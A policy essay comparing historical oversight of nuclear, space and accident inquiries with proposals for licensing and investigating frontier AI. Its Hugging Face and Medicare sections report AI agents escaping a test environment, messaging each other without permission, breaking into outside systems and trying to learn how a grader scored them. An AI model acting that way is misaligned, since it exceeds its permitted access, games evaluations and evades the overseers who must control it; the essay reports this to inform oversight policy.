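Two other bills come closer to a reactor license. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, based on the work of independent evaluators. The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, extendable by another 30. The developer would generally have to adopt the NSA's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

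The table compares the main arrangements with the older licenses:

| Arrangement | Who must submit | What reviewers examine | Who can refuse | Hearing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reactor license, from 1962 | Every owner | Design, site, finances, construction | AEC | Public, open to affected people |
| Launch license | Every private launch company | Risk to the public, insurance | FAA | For the company |
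| Executive order, June 2026 | Nobody | Cyber capabilities | Nobody, on paper | None |
| White House accord | Nobody | Safety, through auditors | Nobody | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, from 2028 | Compliance | Nobody before release | None before release |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models | Risk assessments, tests, sometimes the model itself | Commission, usually after release | For the company |
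| FRONTIER Act, July version | Developers, by size | Compliance, catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | For the company, after an order |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier developers | The model, before internal or outside use | Commerce Secretary | "Due process", according to its sponsors |

### Whether to license AI models

The best argument for a license is that it puts the burden of proof on the company, which would have to show that its model was acceptably safe. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would instead have to show that a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, using information that came mostly from the company and the evaluator it had hired. If the evidence were inconclusive, the model could be released under the Act but not under a licensing rule. Requiring a license seems more reasonable when a failure could kill many people who never agreed to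 the risk.

Anthropic's proposal puts even more of the burden on the government. Under a draft bill it shared with members of Congress, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). This power seems narrower than the one in the company's June framework, which Khan describes as letting the government block or reverse the release of models that failed its tests. Requiring a judge's approval is a good safeguard against another order like June's, but a model can do damage while lawyers prepare the case.

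A license also has to apply before the danger begins. An unfinished reactor contains no radioactive fuel and can't melt down, so the AEC could safely leave its final decision until construction ended. An AI model can be dangerous as soon as it is trained. OpenAI had not released the model that attacked Hugging Face in July, so a license required only for public release would not have covered it. The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap, because it applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, where this attack began. The SAFE AI draft handles the problem better by requiring tests before internal use.

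Opponents of licensing can fairly say that nobody knows how to measure some of the risks. Khan points out that there is no accepted test for loss of control or for AI systems improving themselves, and that OpenAI's plan does not define "severe risk". An "adequate safety" standard would leave officials free to approve whatever they liked. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a hazard scale modeled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, with stricter safeguards at each level. The scale would be useful, but someone still has to work out how to place a model on it. The emergency-cooling dispute suggests that a regulator can license a technology with poor measurements if outsiders can challenge them in public. The AEC licensed reactors for years using calculations it had barely tested, and the hearing improved those calculations.

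Delay is a more practical objection. After the Calvert Cliffs decision, the AEC issued hardly any new reactor licenses for about 18 months. On Long Island, a utility began building the Shoreham plant in 1973 and received a full operating license in 1989, after a long fight over evacuation plans. By then it had agreed to close the plant, which had cost more than $5 billion and never sold power commercially. Rising interest rates, slowing demand for electricity and poor management of some projects also made reactors slow and expensive to build. Even a short delay would matter to AI companies. If a developer released a major model every four months, a 60-day review would take up half the time before the next one.

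Several proposals therefore let a developer proceed if the agency misses its deadline. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but CAISI could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation wasn't finished in time. Beier and MacCarthy propose licenses based on independent audits, with automatic approval after a set period, as in American merger reviews. Khan observes that a requirement like OpenAI's is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. CAISI's annual appropriation was $15 million in June 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), which proposed $100 million. A Congress that disliked licensing could keep the budget so small that CAISI missed every deadline. The launch law has a better rule, under which an agency that misses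 its deadline must explain the delay to Congress and the company must keep waiting.

Companies can also capture the agency that licenses them. The AEC wanted nuclear power to succeed, and the main AI bills would give their new powers to the Commerce Department, which exists partly to promote American business. Private evaluators have a conflict of interest too, because the developer chooses and presumably pays them. The FRONTIER Act would require GAO to report every year on whether they remain independent of the industry. Government testers avoid that problem but may depend on the companies for methods and staff. Khan warns that an agency that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from whichever party understands the technology best. A complicated license may also protect the largest developers, who can easily afford it, from new competitors.

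A more drastic proposal would license the companies themselves. Representative Pramila Jayapal wants AI companies to obtain federal charters, as national banks do, and renew them every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Congress itself would approve companies worth $1 billion or more. Her plan doesn't define an AI company. A congressional vote on each of these firms would also invite more lobbying than the reactor companies ever needed.

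Separating promotion from regulation helps prevent regulatory capture, but the AEC's history suggests that outsiders with legal rights did more. Unions took Fermi 1 to the Supreme Court, residents brought the Calvert Cliffs case, and a small group of scientists exposed the weak evidence on emergency cooling. They mostly failed to stop the plants, but they forced the agency to explain itself and sometimes to change its rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the developer could ask for a hearing, so nobody could challenge a decision not to act against a model. If Congress creates a license, it should let outside experts and affected groups question the company and its evaluators before a small technical board. A hearing like the one on emergency cooling would take far too long, but a board could probably finish within a 30-day review if it relied on written evidence and a day or two of questions.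 It would hear evidence about hacking methods and weapons in a closed session.

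## Inquiries after accidents

A licensing board has to judge dangers before they occur. After an accident, investigators have wreckage, witnesses and public pressure for answers, so for a few months they can often learn things that regulators could not. But the people responsible, who sometimes appoint the inquiry, also have the most reason to influence it then.

| Accident | Who appointed the main inquiry | Power to get evidence | What the public saw |
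| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Windscale fire, 1957 | The authority that ran the reactor | Could question its own staff | A summary after four weeks, the report after 30 years |
| Apollo fire, 1967 | NASA | NASA's authority over staff and contractors | Full report after ten weeks |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | President Carter | Subpoenas, under a special law | Full report after seven months |
| Challenger, 1986 | President Reagan | Federal agencies had to cooperate, but no subpoenas | Full report after four months |
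| Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI, by invitation | None | Report after six weeks, with OpenAI's redactions |

### The Apollo fire

On January 27, 1967, a fire in an Apollo spacecraft killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, in which many ordinary materials burn fiercely. The hatch opened inward, so the rising pressure held it shut.

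After the Apollo 1 fire, James Webb, who ran NASA, persuaded President Lyndon Johnson to let the agency investigate itself. Six of the review board's eight members worked for NASA, and one of them, Maxime Faget, had helped design the spacecraft. The board still did careful technical work. Its engineers took the burned spacecraft apart and compared it with an undamaged one. They never found exactly what started the fire, though they thought it was probably an electrical fault. The board criticized the wiring, the flammable materials and NASA's failure to treat the test as dangerous. NASA fitted a hatch that opened outward in seconds, removed much of the flammable material, and mixed nitrogen into the cabin air on the launch pad. The first Apollo crew flew in October 1968.

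The board wrote much less about how NASA had supervised North American Aviation, the company that built the spacecraft. The Senate discovered more about this. In late 1965 General Samuel Phillips, the Apollo program director, had taken a team to review the company's work. That December he wrote to its president that he was "definitely not satisfied", and enclosed notes on delays, rising costs and poor workmanship.

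Senator Walter Mondale heard about the review and asked NASA's leaders about it at a hearing in February 1967. They did not acknowledge that it existed, and Webb seems not to have known about it. NASA then resisted publishing the report, partly to keep its dealings with contractors frank. Representative William Ryan of New York obtained a copy and made it public that spring.

The Senate committee concluded in January 1968 that the problems Phillips found had not caused the fire, but that NASA should have told Congress about them. The first conclusion is plausible, because Phillips had written mostly about schedules, costs and management. Mondale still complained of NASA's "lack of candor". Congress had voted billions of dollars for Apollo without being told that Phillips, the program's director, thought its main contractor was doing badly.

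In August 1967 Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to review NASA's plans and warn its administrator about hazards. The panel could have up to nine members, no more than four of them from NASA. It gave NASA permanent outside critics, but they could not stop a launch. The commission that investigated the next fatal accident found the panel's work too general to have prevented it.

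### Challenger and the two estimates

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA again began its own investigation. Six days later President Ronald Reagan appointed a 13-member commission chaired by William Rogers, a former secretary of state. It included the astronauts Neil Armstrong and Sally Ride and the physicist Richard Feynman.

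Rogers at first expected to rely heavily on NASA's work. Then, at a closed session on February 10, Allan McDonald, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, told the commission that the company's engineers had argued against launching in such cold weather. Their managers had overruled them the night before the flight, after NASA officials challenged their evidence. The commission soon asked NASA to keep anyone involved in the launch decision out of the investigation.

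The commission found that cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of the boosters, and hot gas had escaped through the joint. It also found that the senior officials who approved the launch had never heard about the engineers' objections. It held many of its hearings in public and published thousands of pages of testimony. When Thiokol moved McDonald and Roger Boisjoly, another engineer who had objected to the launch, to lesser jobs, commissioners and members of Congress protested, and the company put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. Shuttles did not fly again until September 1988.

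Feynman asked people at NASA how likely they thought it was that a flight would end in the loss of the shuttle. Working engineers tended to say about 1 in 100, while managers said 1 in 100,000. If every flight has the same independent chance *p* of a loss, the chance of at least one loss in *n* flights is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Challenger was on the program's 25th flight, so the two estimates give:

- **1 in 100:** 1 − 0.99^25, or about 22 percent
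- **1 in 100,000:** 1 − 0.99999^25, or about 0.025 percent

The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 therefore made a loss within 25 flights almost 900 times as likely as the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 did. One accident makes the managers' figure very hard to defend, though it can't show that 1 in 100 was exactly right, since 1 in 50 or 1 in 200 would also fit fairly well. Feynman noted that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. The program ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

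A NASA safety paper had justified the low estimate of risk partly on the grounds that, for a vehicle with a crew, the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". This confuses how safe a vehicle needs to be with how safe it is. The commission included Feynman's analysis as an appendix only after he threatened to take his name off its report, so even a fairly independent inquiry could have left out one of its most useful findings.

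NASA created a new safety office that reported directly to its administrator. But after the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators concluded that NASA had fallen back into several of the same habits, including treating a known defect as normal because earlier flights had survived it.

### Windscale and Kyshtym

In the fall of 1957, two plants that made plutonium for bombs had serious accidents eleven days apart. The British government published a partial account of its accident within a month, while the Soviet government hid its own for more than thirty years.

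On October 10, 1957, workers at Windscale, in northwest England, discovered that a reactor's core was on fire. Radioactive iodine escaped, and officials banned the sale of milk from about 200 square miles of farmland. The chairman of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the site, appointed an inquiry under William Penney, the physicist who had led Britain's bomb program. The inquiry finished its report on October 26.

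Prime Minister Harold Macmillan kept Penney's report secret and gave Parliament a shorter account on November 8. He was trying to persuade the United States to share nuclear secrets again, and he feared that the full report would make Britain look incompetent. Staff at the site thought the published version blamed them unfairly, but the evidence they might have used to defend themselves was secret. The government released the full report in January 1988. The public had learned only in the 1980s that the fire had also released polonium, which is much more dangerous than iodine if inhaled or swallowed.

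The milk ban gave residents some protection even without the full report. The accident also led the authority to close both of the site's plutonium reactors for good, and led Parliament to require licenses for civil reactors in 1959. But the new law did not apply to the authority's own sites, including Windscale.

On September 29, 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plant in the Urals after its cooling failed. Soviet officials moved about 10,000 people out of the contaminated area, many of them months later, and most were not told why. People in the West named the accident after Kyshtym, a nearby town, because the closed city beside the plant did not appear on maps.

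Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist in exile, described the disaster in *New Scientist* in November 1976. The head of the UK Atomic Energy Authority dismissed his account as "rubbish". In 1977, in response to a public records request, the CIA released documents showing that it had known about an accident there for years. Soviet officials admitted the explosion in June 1989. Until then, engineers elsewhere who stored similar waste had no official account of what had gone wrong to learn from.

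### Three Mile Island and the industry's inspectors

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Misleading instruments led the operators to think the reactor had too much water, so they reduced the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted. The containment held, and little radiation reached the public, but well over 100,000 people left, partly because official advice was confusing.

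After the Three Mile Island accident, President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission of 12 under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Its members included a union leader, nuclear engineers and a woman who lived near the plant. Carter could not grant the commission subpoena power himself, so Congress did so by resolution. The commission could then take sworn testimony from the utility and the reactor's manufacturer, which were private companies.

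Investigators of Three Mile Island discovered that a valve had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977. Operators there had also reduced the emergency cooling too soon, but the reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues in early 1978 that the same mistake at full power could damage a core. He wanted the company to send operators clearer instructions. Departments were still passing his warning between them when the Three Mile Island accident happened 13 months later.

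In its October 1979 report on the Three Mile Island accident, the Kemeny Commission concluded that the main problem was people and organizations, not equipment. It criticized operator training, control room design and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose staff concentrated on large pipe breaks and neglected smaller failures. It recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. President Carter declined to do so but gave the chairman more power. The NRC tightened training rules and put permanent inspectors at every plant.

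The utilities acted before regulators had finished new rules. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams that include experienced staff from other utilities to inspect each plant about every two years. INPO grades each plant, discusses the grades privately with chief executives, and circulates lessons from accidents and near misses. Insurers take its findings seriously, and a major accident at one plant could cost every other owner money.

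INPO probably contributed to the large improvement in American reactor operations over the next two decades, but stricter NRC rules and the pursuit of profit also helped. Its influence has often depended on the public regulator. At Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, INPO privately criticized management for years with little effect. The NRC shut the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote harshly to the utility's directors, and the company's two top executives soon left.

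The public rarely sees INPO's reports or grades. INPO shares the reports with the NRC in confidence, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. Plant managers may speak more openly as a result, but residents can't tell whether INPO gave their local reactor a poor grade.

### Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The order of events comes mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

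- **Late May:** An OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet without permission and leaving messages for other agents.
- **July 5:** OpenAI opened a security investigation after agents caused an outage. The leaders of that response did not know about the messages or understand their significance. Testing resumed within days.
- **July 11–13:** Agents carried out the main attack on Hugging Face.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. It had already told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.
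- **July 19–21:** An alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected its agents to the attack on July 20, and told Hugging Face and the public on July 21.
- **August 26:** OpenAI published its technical report, and outside researchers published theirs.

Hugging Face published its own account in late July. Fortune (2026) reports that a Hugging Face employee concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

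OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing evidence against itself. Its technical report shows that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). As at Babcock & Wilcox, somebody inside the company had noticed the problem, but the people who could have stopped it did not find out in time.

### What the outside researchers could see

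OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the agents' behavior. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They received more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. That was too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI tools that often made mistakes.

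They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. They also concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how an automated program scored the test, more than to steal the answers. OpenAI's own report called looking up solutions a primary driver, although it acknowledged that most agents already had the right answers. The difference matters for prevention because protecting the answers better might not have been enough to stop the agents.

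OpenAI set the scope and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later intrusion into its own systems, and how the company had investigated the problem and planned to fix it. The researchers therefore couldn't judge whether managers should have stopped the tests in early July, the kind of question the Rogers and Kemeny commissions spent most of their time on. OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information from the published report. METR said that, apart from the cuts it identified, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

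The researchers also admitted feeling pressure not to be too harsh, because companies might then not invite outsiders after the next incident. METR wrote that this had affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stood by its findings. A body with a legal right to investigate would have less reason to worry. The National Transportation Safety Board, for example, can subpoena records after an American plane crash. The airline and manufacturer help with the technical work, but the board writes the report.

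According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a thorough investigation would need to include running the models involved, seeing complete records, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behavior. Most of this resembles the access that earlier accident investigators had. Rogers's commission could question engineers separately from their managers, and the Apollo board had a second spacecraft to examine.

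### The Senate and the Federal Trade Commission

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chaired a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation on September 9. He asked OpenAI for documents and answers to 16 questions by October 1, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. His main question was why OpenAI had continued testing after it saw agents misbehave, a question METR could not examine.

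Hawley also objected that the outside researchers could not run the model responsible for 95 percent of the agents' attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted important details, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). The first complaint seems stronger, given METR's statement about the redactions. Researchers can learn what a model did from old records, but they would have to run it again to test whether it would do the same thing under slightly different conditions.

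OpenAI responded to the senators' inquiries by pointing to its published report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hawley had sent a letter rather than a subpoena, so OpenAI could choose what to answer. He will also lose his chairmanship in January, and the Democrats who take over may investigate other subjects.

In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It also plans to question top executives, according to an unnamed source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. If a company refuses to comply, the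 FTC can ask a court to enforce its demands.

The FTC can probably get evidence that METR could not, but its legal question is narrower, mainly whether the companies deceived or unfairly harmed consumers. OpenAI could have made a dangerous engineering mistake without misleading any customer. The agency also normally keeps such evidence confidential, at least until it brings a case. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the agency is investigating METR too. That investigation might reveal more about the access OpenAI allowed, but it could also discourage other small organizations from taking on this work. Neither the FTC nor Hawley appears to have published any findings by early December.

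### The delayed notice to Australia

On June 18, almost a month before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It obtained some nonpublic statistics and internal files, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

OpenAI discovered the Australian breach on August 11 while reviewing old records, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), and told the Australian government 30 days later. It had told Hugging Face one day after finding the connection. The review was enormous, which may explain some of the delay. But nobody in Australia had noticed the breach there, while Hugging Face had already announced its own and gone to the police.

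Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized to an Australian parliamentary committee on October 6. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before giving notice, but now thought it better to give notice with partial information. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had kept quiet, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Sam Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said OpenAI had since reported a separate breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours.

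The government was slow too. OpenAI emailed a public address for security tips on September 10, and staff did not read the message for almost 36 hours. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the next few days from nearly 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister gave to Parliament on November 23 at a senator's request. Officials rated the breach "low" in impact and took nine days to tell the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute. The agency's head of cybersecurity also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

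Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September. His deputy, Richard Marles, said the agents' contact with three other government websites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. One of those sites belonged to the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, and the state's premier later said an agent had accessed a research database there. Marles was probably repeating early information, but his mistake is a good reason for an inquiry to publish corrections as it learns more.

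Albanese had ordered a rapid review, and on November 10 his government accepted all 18 of its recommendations. The government released the recommendations but not the findings or the full report, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Macmillan at least gave Parliament an account of what had gone wrong at Windscale. The Medicare portal had little military value, so Australia has a weaker excuse than Britain had for withholding the report, although it could reasonably remove details of security weaknesses it hasn't fixed.

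Albanese also promised an AI regulator and mandatory incident reports, in a law he plans to introduce in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The review only asked officials to "consider" compulsory reporting, and its recommendations do not create a legal duty. A useful law would start the reporting deadline when a company first has good evidence of a breach, even if it is still investigating. It should also name a government office to read reports around the clock, since a 48-hour rule would achieve little if a report then sat unread for 36 hours.

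## What the older mechanisms depended on, and whether AI meets those conditions

Most of the older mechanisms depended on who paid for a project and how long it took to build. A budget vote works only if the public is paying, and a regulator can enforce a license requirement only if it can find whatever needs a license. A commission with subpoena power depends less on these conditions, since it can question a private utility about as well as it can question a government agency.

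The older mechanisms depended most on six conditions. Public financing is the easiest to check for AI. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), published for the think tank CNAS, reports that the United States has 74.4 percent of the world's computing power and that private owners hold almost 94 percent of the US share. The table applies all six conditions to the leading American developers in late 2026.

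| Condition | Mechanisms that needed it | Holds for frontier AI? | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public financing | Budget votes and GAO audits. Congress stopped the supersonic transport by refusing money. | No | Private owners hold almost 94 percent of American computing power. |
| Dominant government buyer | Contract rights and standards set through purchasing. Apollo could reject whole batches of chips. | No | Government contracts bring Anthropic less than 1 percent of its revenue. |
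| Physical bottleneck | Reactor and launch licenses, export controls, nuclear secrecy. The 1946 law covered a few rare materials. | Partly | Frontier training needs tens of thousands of advanced chips, but finished weights are easy to copy. |
| State expertise equal to the contractor's | Licensing and contract supervision. NASA's managers found the faults at North American Aviation. | Mostly no | CAISI had $15 million a year in June 2026. The government does know more about nuclear weapons. |
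| Time between design and use | Two-stage reactor permits, waiting periods, long hearings. The hearing on emergency cooling took about a year and a half. | Mostly no | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing. |
| Overseer independent of the program | Licensing, audits and inquiries. Rogers's commission had to keep NASA's launch officials out of its investigation. | Partly | No agency owns a developer, but the Commerce Department promotes the industry and developers choose their evaluators. |

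Subpoenas and incident reports need few of these conditions, so they are easier to apply to AI than budget votes are. The old projects didn't always meet the conditions either. In 1962, the Bell Report found that government expertise was eroding. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted the reactors it licensed, so an AI regulator could match it while falling well short of the ideal.

### Comparing the sums

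The White House has compared its Genesis Mission, a program to use AI in science, with the Manhattan Project. The historian Adam Tooze rejects the comparison in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, the Arabic version of a *Financial Times* column. The state ran the wartime project, whereas technology companies first paid for AI from their own cash and now increasingly depend on Wall Street.

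The table below converts the older costs to 2025 dollars using the US Consumer Price Index, which averaged 18.0 in 1945, 32.4 in 1966 and about 322 in 2025. It treats all Manhattan Project spending as 1945 dollars and all Apollo spending as 1966 dollars, since NASA's budget peaked that year. For example, $2.2 billion × 322 ÷ 18.0 is about $39 billion. The last column divides each original sum by US economic output in a single year.

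| | Period | Original cost | In 2025 dollars | Share of one year's US output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project | To the end of the war | $2.2 billion | $39 billion | 1.0% (1945) |
| Apollo | 1961–1972 | About $25 billion | About $250 billion | 3.1% (1966) |
| Capital spending planned by four companies | 2026 alone | About $725 billion | Not adjusted | 2.3% (2025) |

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest a total of $725 billion, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. That is about 18 times the cost of the Manhattan Project and three times the cost of Apollo, although Apollo was larger relative to the economy.

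Both comparisons are imperfect. The companies' $725 billion covers one year, while Apollo's cost was spread over several years and averaged about $21 billion a year in 2025 dollars. The $725 billion includes much more than AI training, such as ordinary cloud computing and Amazon's warehouses, but it leaves out most salaries, which the Manhattan Project's total includes. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the four companies, though they rent computing power from some of them.

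The source of the money matters more for accountability than the amount. Tooze cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Much of that went to private contractors, but it was public money, so Congress could have refused to approve it. With AI, some of the money now goes from private companies to the government. According to a Townhall opinion piece, *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), several developers have committed $2.4 billion worth of computing power to the Genesis Mission.

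### Uranium, chips and copies

Nuclear programs are hard to hide. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin 2026), a Hoover Institution paper, lists the industrial plants, rare materials and test explosions that inspectors can find. According to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, British and American weather aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. Even then, some senior American officials did not want to believe that the test had happened. Rocket launches are even harder to hide, and they need a site that the authorities can close.

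Koonin argues that AI has no equivalent. A data center that trains a language model looks much like one that forecasts the weather, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. He writes that nobody could tell from outside that a rented cluster was training a model with 70 billion parameters (individual weights).

Koonin's example model is well below the frontier. By a common estimate, training takes six computing operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text. If the model learned from 15 trillion tokens, training would take about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of the 10^26 threshold in California's law. If each advanced chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, finishing in 100 days would take about 1,800 chips for Koonin's model and about 29,000 for one at the threshold. A customer might rent 1,800 chips without attracting much attention, but 29,000 would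 fill a large data center, and the chips' supplier would probably know who was using them.

Another Hoover paper, Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, gives more reasons to think a bottleneck exists. It lists several limits on AI development, including the small number of advanced chip factories and lithography machines, the supply of electricity, and a pool of only a few hundred elite engineers. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make nearly all of those chips.

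This bottleneck mostly disappears after training. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium for every bomb, but someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips a given model requires. Vermeer warns that hardware controls may fail if people can eventually build dangerous models with general-purpose computers. Governments can probably notice frontier training, and they can restrict a model that runs only on its developer's servers, as the June export order showed, but they have little hope of recalling leaked weights.

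### Expertise and time

According to Egan and colleagues, most technical expertise in advanced AI belongs to a handful of companies, which lack the government's national security expertise and have little commercial reason to manage national security risks. Neither the companies nor the government can judge a dangerous model very well alone.

Ferguson puts CAISI's budget at $10 million, which he thinks is less than a senior researcher at a top AI company earns. Even the larger figure of $15 million is one dollar for every $48,000 that the four companies planned to invest in 2026.

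Overseers of AI also have little time to act. The Fermi 1 reactor started up seven years after the AEC issued its construction permit. Egan and colleagues report that OpenAI's models went from 36 percent on one test of graduate-level science questions in 2023 to 85 percent in 2025. They want the government to prepare its responses now, including a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements fail. Someone would still have to recognize when to use that plan.

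Speed helps overseers in one way. A developer can withdraw a model and repair its safeguards within weeks, as Anthropic did in June, whereas a utility could spend years fixing a serious flaw in a finished reactor.

### A government project

A government could restore several of the missing conditions by building frontier AI itself. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares the technology to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it can't be left to oligarchs.

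Milder versions would leave the companies partly in private hands. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* cites the federal dam and factories at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, which Henry Ford tried to acquire in 1921. Congress turned him down and later put the dam under the Tennessee Valley Authority. Kim describes proposals for public control of some computing and electricity, and for "golden shares" that would let a government veto a company's decisions when public safety was at risk. A golden share would give the government power over a company without making taxpayers finance it, but officials would still need to understand the decisions they were vetoing.

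AI companies' leaders want more government involvement, though Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) notes that neither Dario Amodei nor Sam Altman has proposed nationalization. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, suspects that AI companies want the government to take over their legal liabilities. Karp sells to the same government customers and has his own interests, but his suspicion is a good reason to ask who would pay for past mistakes if the state took over.

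*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) provides the most detailed plan, but takes no position on whether such a project would be a good idea. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the President might use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept government contracts and to reserve scarce computing power for the project. This could amount to nationalization without a change of ownership. Lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this use, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

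The case for a single project is fairly strong on safety and security. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) acknowledges that one well-guarded project would give thieves fewer targets than several companies do. Its managers could stop training without worrying that a less careful American competitor would overtake them. Congress would control the budget, and government scientists could examine every model before anyone used it.

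### How analysts would restrain it

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress create a civilian board of technical experts that could block major steps. The project's staff would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the next step was acceptably safe. They would do this before and after the main training run, before any internal use, and whenever a model gained new access to data or systems. At each stage, work could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved.

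She takes several other safeguards from older institutions:

- Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run, much as a Toyota worker can stop a production line. A longer stop would need approval from increasingly senior people.
- Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could take the dispute to a panel, as employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can. Someone else could represent them so that they stayed anonymous.
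- An emergency channel would carry warnings to the President. It would resemble a system for urgent intelligence set up in 1959, which in its first year cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than one.
- A team separate from the project's safety managers would estimate the risk at every stage, and a special inspector general could audit the whole project.

The power to say no is the most important of these. In 1945 four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the atomic bomb, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding. The safety board for the Energy Department's nuclear weapons facilities, created in the late 1980s, can inspect the facilities and make recommendations, but the department may reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants her board to have more authority than either group.

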